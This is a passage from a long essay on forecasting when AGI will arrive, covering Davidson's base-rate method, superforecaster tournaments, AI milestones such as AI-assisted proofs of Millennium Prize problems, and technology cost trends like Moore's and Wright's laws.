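| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history, allowing for faster technological progress today | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they took to resolve | About 1/170 | Least informative |

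The first class suits AGI best, since building it has been a central aim of AI research from the beginning. A median of 75 years would mean a first-trial probability of about 1/76, which would give AGI a 10% chance by 2036. But all 11 cases are successes. A list that included failed efforts would have a longer median, or no median at all if most of the efforts never succeeded. Davidson's cautious estimate allows for this, and for AGI being unusually hard, by assuming a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. This assumption, which is a judgment rather than a measurement, gives a first-trial probability of 1/300.

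The class of technologies under way in 2020 is a check on the method. If every field with a grand aim had a high chance of success each year, the world would regularly see transformative inventions, and it doesn't. If ten attempts produce half a success per decade, each has a 1 in 200 chance per year. Davidson's ceiling of 1 in 100 is higher, presumably because these attempts had already failed for years, which made their chance lower by 2020 than when they began. He puts very little stock in the exact numbers.

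The reference class of transformative developments also gives only an upper bound on the probability of AGI, because AGI is less likely in any year than a transformative development of some kind. The bound is rough because the class contains at most two cases, and perhaps none as large as AGI would be. It does help quantify the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be believable. If such changes are rare, the chance of AGI in any one year should be low, but it need not be close to zero.

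The mathematical conjectures have the best data but the weakest connection to AGI. They also show how much the base rate depends on which cases are selected. Mathematicians resolved about one in 170 of the AI Impacts conjectures each year, and these were not chosen for difficulty. The Clay Institute did choose the Millennium Prize Problems for difficulty, and their rough rate was one in 700 a year.

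Davidson combined the classes by judgment, without a formula. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives AGI a 1.5 to 9% chance by 2036, and said that someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. His central estimate is the same as the cautious estimate from the first class, so the other three classes mainly rule out much higher values. Epoch AI lists his first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his probability of AGI by 2036.

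Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. They also suggested using the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, for example from Charles Babbage's designs for a computer to Alan Turing's work, and treating AGI as a milestone in automation or economic growth. Davidson did not work out what these would imply. The ancient ambitions would surely lower the estimate, since people have achieved few of them, but most had no serious scientific field behind them for most of their history.

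### The calculation from 2026

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures. The table shows the formula's results from that point, again with one virtual success and a start in 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 3095 |
| 1/300 | 3% | 6% | 17% | 2395 |
| 1/100 | 6% | 12% | 30% | 2195 |
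| 1/50 | 8% | 17% | 38% | 2145 |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12% | 25% | 51% | 2097 |

The 17% for 2050 is hard to defend on this method because it relies on 1/50, which is above the ceilings Davidson took from two of his own classes. The 12% is at the top of his preferred range.

In spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel in effect gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, far above the 23% that even Laplace's rule gives. If failures count from 1956 and there is one virtual success, no first-trial probability can raise the result to 40%. Counting failures from 2000 would make 40% possible, but only with a first-trial probability of about 1/6, and Davidson thinks anything above 1/50 would be difficult to justify.

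Different definitions are unlikely to explain the gap. Davidson's AGI must cost no more than a person, while LEAP's may cost up to five times as much, but Davidson says that small changes in the definition would probably not change his judgments about reference classes.

The superforecasters must therefore be relying on something other than the number of years that have passed without AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives about 5% by 2047. By Bayes' rule, raising that to 40% requires evidence that is about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2047 as if it does not. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the evidence must be about four times as likely. Evidence from outside the calendar base rate, such as rapid progress on tests of AI or the opinions of well-informed people, could be that strong.

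In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters also relied on more than the number of years without AGI, at least for distant dates. Their 20.5% for 2050 was close to what the formula gave at the time with a first-trial probability of 1/50, but their 74.8% for 2100 was well above the 54% from Laplace's rule. The formula lowers the yearly chance of AGI with each year that passes without it, so it leaves a large probability that AGI takes centuries, which is longer than the superforecasters expected.

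### Counting research or computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He used a percentage because each extra year of work usually adds less than the one before, and because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

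To set the first-trial probability, he assumed that 1/300 per year was right for a field growing at a typical speed, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of research in the United States between 1930 and 2014. AI was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers, so it goes through about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year as a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. Putting 160 and 40 into the formula gives 8%, nearly double the calendar estimate.

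The estimate rises less than the effort does because the extra research also means more past failures. It is also sensitive to the growth rate, which Davidson's sources suggested could be 3 to 21% a year, giving a 3 to 11% chance of AGI by 2036. If research effort grew 11% a year until 2050, the same method would now give about an 11% chance of AGI by then, compared with 6% when counting calendar years.

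For computing power, the unit is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To convert between computing power and research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. AI research had roughly doubled over a similar period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

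A typical field takes about 16 years to double its total research, so each doubling of computing power counts as a little over three ordinary years. Davidson counted about 59 doublings from the computing power $1 would have bought in 1956 to the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which equals 193 ordinary years of failure. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold by 2036 and the largest training run cost $100 million, there would be 11 more doublings, equal to about 37 more ordinary years. The formula then gives a 7% probability of AGI by 2036. With a $100 billion training run, Davidson's figure is 13%.

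His central estimate for computing power is higher still, at 15%, because he averaged these results with others based on biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Another uses the far larger amount performed by all animal nervous systems during evolution, and counts failures only from the point when developers could match two weeks of a brain's activity. Davidson concedes that including them departs somewhat from the spirit of his project. They rest on theories about what AGI requires, which belong to the inside view, so a forecaster who wants a pure base rate would leave them out.

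His overall estimate gave 30% of the weight to each unit of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Using pessimistic inputs throughout lowered the figures to 1% and 5%, and using optimistic inputs throughout raised them to 18% and 35%.

### How much does 70 years of failure matter?

If the first-trial probability is low, the failures hardly matter. Counting the 64 failures before 2021 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.1% to 4.2% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 1.6% to 1.5% if it is 1/1000. Under Laplace's rule, counting them lowers the chance from 94% to 20%.

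Davidson concludes that the long record of failure to build AGI can't justify a very low probability of it arriving soon. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have other grounds, such as a belief that it would have looked about a thousand years away in 1956. That belief may be right, but the failures since 1956 provide almost no support for it, so the forecaster needs a separate argument.

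The failure to build AGI so far counts heavily against the most optimistic starting views. A forecaster who gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100 in 1956 should have been 83% confident in 1/100 by 2020. The failure is also weak evidence that AGI is impossible. A forecaster who began with a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise used a first-trial probability of 1/300, should have raised that chance only to 23% by 2020.

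The same reasoning undermines the popular shortcut of expecting something to last about as long again as it already has. The shortcut implies that AGI will take about another 70 years. Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same answer, because it starts with no expectation about how long the wait will be. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month, which nobody expects to come down next month because most buildings last much longer. Similarly, a forecaster who uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 thinks from the start that AGI will probably take centuries, so the median wait after 70 failures is another 369 years.

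### Inputs that are out of date

Some of the forecasts behind the 2021 estimates are now out of date. GPT-3, the largest system at the time, had used about $4.6 million of computing. Davidson's low assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and his central estimate allowed for $1 billion. He knew that $100 million was cautious, because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, it would have passed $100 million in 2023. Given today's level of investment in AI, $100 million is implausibly low for 2036.

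Faster spending doesn't necessarily raise the probability, though, because if developers have already used the computing power that Davidson expected them to use later, those trials have already failed. The probability depends on how much further computing power can grow, which a forecaster can't learn from how quickly it has grown so far. Suppose the largest run cost $1 billion in 2026, and the price of computing has fallen as he expected. His method without the biological estimates then gives AGI about a 2.5% chance between 2027 and 2036 if spending stays at $1 billion, and about 6% if it grows to $100 billion.

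Davidson also found that assuming no AGI by 2025 lowered his overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He made this adjustment for readers who thought the systems of 2021 were too far from AGI for it to arrive within five years. Those years have now passed, so 4.6% is closer to what his method implies today, setting aside its outdated forecasts.

The fall also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it ignores evidence about AI itself. Between 2021 and 2025, AI systems gained many new abilities, and many forecasters moved their dates for AGI closer. The person in isolation would have received five more reports of failure and moved her date further away. Davidson intended his estimate as a starting point to which people would add what they knew about AI. He listed the exclusion of such evidence among the estimate's weaknesses and wrote that, for some people,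 this evidence would be the most important of all.

### Are the years really independent attempts?

The method treats AI research as a series of attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. But each year's research builds on the last, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson discusses this objection at greatest length in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and he agrees that the assumption is unrealistic.

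One of his answers is to start the count later. A forecaster who thinks AGI was out of reach for the first ten years can begin in 1966. This is only a partial fix, since the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in a single year.

His better answer is a model in which AGI has several separate parts, each with its own chance of success, and arrives only when all are complete. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%, as in his central case. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. More parts raise the figure because they make early success nearly impossible, so the same 25% has to come from later years. In a version where researchers had to complete the parts in order, the yearly chance of success after 50 years was also within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

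Finally, Davidson answers that the lottery is only a way to generate a curve of probabilities over time. He could have drawn the curve directly, and he doubts that another reasonable curve would change the figure for 2036 by more than a factor of two. His argument for this is informal and, he says, not conclusive. If he is right, the choice of curve matters less than his choice of inputs, which can move the figure from 1% to 18%.

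The model with several parts assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many parts are already complete, so only one may remain. If she knew that three independent parts were still missing after 64 years of work on each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, even with the optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2 for every part. If only one were missing, the chance would be 20%. Sceptics who think that AI still lacks several unrelated abilities can use this to defend a low probability, but they have to show that progress on one ability would not help with the others.

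## How often has AI reached milestones earlier than forecast?

Since 2021, AI systems have usually scored higher on academic tests than forecasters predicted. In 2026, they produced proofs for two famous open problems in mathematics, years before the typical forecaster expected even one. But many forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress in products, robots and AI overall.

Davidson's calendar method leaves out evidence about whether AI reached milestones earlier than forecast. To use this evidence as a reference class, a forecaster needs predictions recorded in advance and needs to count the milestones that came late as well as those that came early.

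### Go, competition mathematics and the researcher surveys

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. People often cite Coulom's guess as an example of AI reaching a milestone early, but it was one specialist's answer to a journalist. He gave no probability and said he didn't like making predictions.

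Forecasters gave firmer numbers in a contest set up in 2021 by the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt, who paid them to predict the best scores on four AI tests. On MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was about 50%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected about 57% and the best system got about 67%. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition holds up against deliberate tampering, so a fair count should include all four tests and not just MATH, the result people remember.

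AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from about 2060 to 2047. Most dates for narrower milestones, such as writing a hit song, also moved earlier, but typically by only about a year. Distant dates have more room to move, but the contrast still suggests that researchers don't work out their AGI dates from particular milestones. The revisions show that researchers were surprised, which is weaker evidence than forecasts scored against outcomes.

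### How the XPT's forecasts turned out

The XPT's organisers wrote their questions in 2022 and scored them regardless of the outcome. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
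|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both badly wrong about the Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, though the experts were less so. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scored 0.84. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

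All four results depended largely on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so anyone who underestimated that was likely to miss every one of them. If we treat them as a single surprise and use the average probabilities, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of only about two and a half. Multiplying the four probabilities together would give the superforecasters about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results and the experts about 1 in 500, a factor of 65, but that assumes the results were independent.

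Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The climate questions help explain how the experts lost their advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

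On these questions, the superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts did in both AI and green technology. That made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on green technology. Six questions are too few to establish a general habit, but "new technology" is too broad a reference class for this purpose, because AI exceeded the forecasts in the same tournament where green technology fell far short of them.

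The participants' overall scores were less impressive than their credentials. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's third percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to continue the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which makes both rules hard to beat. Assuming no change would have failed on the three AI tests and the Olympiad. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even those medians did not beat the trend rule.

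### Forecasts that AI overtook within weeks

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts after several years of such surprises, but some of the forecasts were still too low. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December.

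The score is less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems from a set of only 15 hard ones. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that AI models had already solved. Luck may also have played a part, since a model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast for 2026 was therefore probably too low, but how far the true ability had passed 14% is very uncertain.

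Another LEAP forecast concerned AI models' time horizon at 80% success on software tasks. The longest time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts 3.4 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

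That passed the public's median and came close to the other two with more than seven months left. It is less surprising than the Olympiad result, because even a well-calibrated median should be too low half the time. The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts here, whereas in the XPT they expected slower progress. They forecast that a model would first complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

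### Two Millennium Prize problems

The clearest test of a base rate against recent progress began in August 2025, when LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Dan Mayland explained his reasoning on this question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely about 2030, when a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

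Many low forecasters cited the base rate, which was that one of the seven prize problems had been solved in 25 years. They also doubted that success on tests would carry over to research. One mathematician wrote that students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a prize problem can take a whole career. High forecasters mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and to the January 2025 claim by Demis Hassabis that had influenced Mayland most.

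OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, with its speed becoming infinite. OpenAI's proof concludes that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the computing cost about $6–10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

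On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how prime numbers are spread along the number line.

#### Are the proofs correct?

Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. Code that passes the check may still prove a slightly different statement from the famous one, or it may exploit a fault in the checking software, and Lean has had at least one such fault. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, therefore recommends running several tests before trusting Lean code written by an AI.

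The Riemann proof has passed those tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the announcement. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that are formally proven never to accept a false proof. No person has yet read the whole argument, but an error now seems very unlikely.

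The evidence for the Navier–Stokes proof is good but weaker than for the Riemann proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code had compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the 166-page written one, so checking the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written one. If the Lean code states the problem correctly, it still solves the problem, though the paper may not. Written AI proofs can contain mistakes. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code, and Xena reports that three of those without it have since been retracted over a sign error. As late as December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report,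 said that people had not verified the Navier–Stokes result as confidently as the Riemann one.

OpenAI solved the version of the problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording allows this, but the version with no force remained open. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have solved that version on the same day as the Riemann announcement, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

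#### Who was right?

The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize only after a solution has been published for two years and has won general acceptance. If LEAP waits for the institute, forecasters who gave almost no chance by 2027 will be scored as correct only because of the institute's rules. A decision by 2030 is possible but far from certain, since the only solution to win a prize so far was published more than seven years before the award. The institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that the principles behind the rules remained valid. These include broad acceptance based on understanding, which a proof that nobody has read does not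 yet have.

LEAP also requires a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI. Navier–Stokes is a doubtful case because mathematicians were already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a leading specialist, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next problem solved. OpenAI started its attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew about his approach, which the company denies. The Riemann hypothesis fits the requirement better. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

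The base rate gave a poor forecast of the mathematics, whatever the institute decides. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the 14 months after the survey was about 5%, and the chance of two was about 0.1%. That rate came from people working without AI systems of this kind, and it stopped applying when mathematicians changed how they worked. Mayland gave 40% by 2030 from the same record, which now seems much better judged than staying near the base rate. Hassabis's estimate of a year and a half was wrong about the company but only about two months off on the date.

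### Milestones that came late

Milestones reached earlier than forecast make news, but people rarely announce that a milestone has failed to arrive by its forecast date. A list of memorable cases will therefore lean towards early ones even if forecasts are unbiased.

A subtler bias comes from forecasts that are not yet due. Suppose forecasters in 2022 named 100 milestones and gave each a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040. If their probabilities were right, about ten would have arrived by 2026, all at least 14 years before the median date, and none could be late yet. Someone who looked only at the arrivals would conclude that AI is always early, even though the forecasts were accurate. A fair test compares the number of milestones that have arrived with the number forecasters expected by now. The XPT figures avoid this bias because they are probabilities for outcomes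 by a set date.

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, allows a broader test because researchers gave forecasts for 32 narrow milestones chosen in advance. When Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts in early 2023, he counted ten milestones reached, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. Making all the forecast times 1.5 times longer or shorter would have made them less accurate. AI wrote passable school essays a few years before the median forecast date, while robots that fold laundry as well as a shop assistant were overdue. Levermore's count predates GPT-4 and later models, so a new count might well find more milestones reached early.

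More recently, progress has been slower than several forecasts predicted, including the promises about driverless taxis, the pace of progress in *AI 2027* and the public survey's forecast of SWE-bench Verified scores for the end of 2025. Aidan McLau's forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 was also wrong, though if the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, he was only about eight months early.

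Forecasts made in 2022 about AI in 2025 mostly predicted too little progress, while several made during 2025 about the same year predicted too much. Forecasters may have overcorrected after ChatGPT, but LEAP's panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025, so a simpler explanation is that different people took part. A survey about AI progress attracts people who follow it closely and often expect a lot of it, whereas LEAP also recruited economists and policy researchers.

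### Do early test results mean early AGI?

The tasks that researchers put on tests are unusually short and clearly specified, and a computer can usually mark the answers. These features make it easier for developers to train a model on similar tasks. Organisers of forecasting contests also tend to choose tests that developers are already trying to beat. Scores on such tests can rise well before a model can do the corresponding job, where the instructions are vague and nobody finds out for months whether the work was good.

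Mathematics is an extreme case, because an AI system can use Lean to check at once whether a proof works. Some LEAP forecasters who gave high estimates cited this as a reason to expect a solution to a prize problem. No program can certify that a decision in management or medicine was right, which is a reason not to expect equally early results in those fields.

The low forecasters had relied on a similar distinction within mathematics, between contest problems and research, and it soon proved unreliable. AI reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025, and the Riemann proof followed 16 months later, so the Olympiad result did foreshadow a much harder achievement. A sceptic who now distinguishes between mathematics and other work has a better argument, because other work lacks automatic checking, but should be less confident that the distinction will hold for decades.

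Even in mathematics, solving a problem is only part of the job. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that mathematicians had found it very hard to gain any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important. People also still set the direction. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not meet LEAP's definition of AGI for the work of mathematicians, let alone for all the other occupations the definition covers.

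AI has also caught up with superforecasters on a test of forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The comparison is uncertain because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. The result gives no reason to prefer an AI system's date for AGI to a superforecaster's, because neither has a record of forecasting decades ahead.

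The XPT's results give some extra support to the experts' view of AGI, because the experts had expected AGI sooner and were also less surprised by the results of the AI tests. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks, including those from AI, the correlations were all close to zero. Nobody has yet found a link between short-term accuracy and long-term views, though this comparison doesn't show that accuracy about AI tests is irrelevant to AGI dates. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and the long-term views were about catastrophe, which depends on much more than when AGI arrives.

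The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%. If he does, the result will have been nine times as likely on the specialists' forecast as on the superforecasters'. If he doesn't, it will have been only about 1.1 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast (99% against 91%), so four more years without AGI would do very little to show which group had the better comparison.

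## Does a measured improvement trend supply a better reference class?

A measured trend is a good basis for forecasting how AI will score on a particular test in two or three years, and a better one than the record of failed AI predictions or the history of electricity. It is a much weaker basis for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows which score would amount to AGI.

This reference class consists of technologies whose cost or performance people measured for years and found to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Unlike the XPT teams' comparisons, it has a figure for every year, so researchers can use the data up to some past date to forecast the later figures, then check how far off the forecasts are. AI seems to belong in the class, since some measures of its abilities have risen steadily for several years.

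### Moore's law and Wright's law

In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The pace later slowed to a doubling every two years, according to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, so even the most famous steady trend has not kept to one rate. In its general form, Moore's law says that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

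cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is the starting cost and m is the rate of improvement.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on the cost of building aircraft. He thought that cost depended on experience, measured by x, the total number of units made so far:

cost = B × x^(−w)

If w is 0.32, for example, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% a year, just as it would under Moore's law. But if sales slow and the next doubling takes ten years, the cost falls by only about 2% a year. Under Moore's law it would keep falling by about 11% a year, because the cost depends only on time.

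While production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast, so nobody can tell from the data which one is true. Their forecasts differ only when that growth slows. AI's trends have the same ambiguity because AI companies have increased their spending and computing power very quickly.

### How well have such trends predicted?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, forecast later costs, and repeated this for other cutoff years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecasting errors, so they dropped it from the comparison.

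The choice of technology affected the forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that when Moore's law predicts too much progress, Wright's law usually does too, by a similar amount.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured them on a logarithmic scale and found that the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year, so the error grew at an increasing pace. Using data ending in 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

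Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors ought to be. They treated y, the logarithm of the cost, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk with drift, each year's value is last year's value plus a steady drift μ (negative if the cost is falling) and a random shock n. Shocks last in this model, so if a silicon shortage raises solar prices, the next forecast starts from the higher price rather than the old trend line. Similarly, when a new AI model scores far above the trend, a forecaster using a random walk starts from the new score, whereas one who fits a line through all the data expects later scores to fall back towards that line.

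If μ comes from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The unit is the square of the technology's typical yearly fluctuation. The first τ in the brackets accounts for shocks accumulating over time. The τ²/m term accounts for the possibility that the forecaster has misjudged the drift, which is more likely with a short record and adds more error to a long forecast. The fraction in front accounts for her also having to estimate the size of the yearly fluctuations. The table gives the square root of the result, which is a typical error measured in yearly fluctuations.

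| Years ahead | Typical error, drift from 5 yearly changes | Typical error, drift from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from six years of data and up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the researchers allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

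Their solar forecast shows how the method produces a probability. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly fluctuations of about 15%. The middle forecast for 2030 was 18% of the 2013 price. The typical error over that time, allowing for runs of good and bad years, was a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. The chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 was about 5%, because that would take an error more than one and a half times the typical size.

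### Which technologies are in the class?

These results apply to technologies that are already known to improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, petrol and maize. They based this decision on each technology's full record, so a forecaster at an earlier date could not have made the same selection. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation.

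Nuclear and solar power show how hard it can be to tell early on which technologies will become cheaper. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of nuclear electricity had doubled or tripled. For several decades, American experts underestimated nuclear costs by a factor of about three, so experts are sometimes too optimistic about a technology's progress.

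AI has already improved for years by several measures, so the risk for a forecaster is now that its progress will slow or stop, not that it will turn out like nuclear power from the start. The back-tests include some technologies whose trends changed, and Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But a database of technologies with long records probably leaves out many that people gave up on early.

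### Solar power and the official forecasts

Solar power is the clearest case of extrapolation beating cautious expert forecasts. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020, from nine teams that model energy and climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, or about 23% over the decade, and none reached 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

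The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made a similar mistake about how many solar panels people would install. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's successive projections with what happened. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected that yearly installations would stay about level, but they kept growing rapidly. Even the agency's most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that the IEA's wind and solar forecast for 2021 rose by nearly 40% within a year, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than the agency expected.

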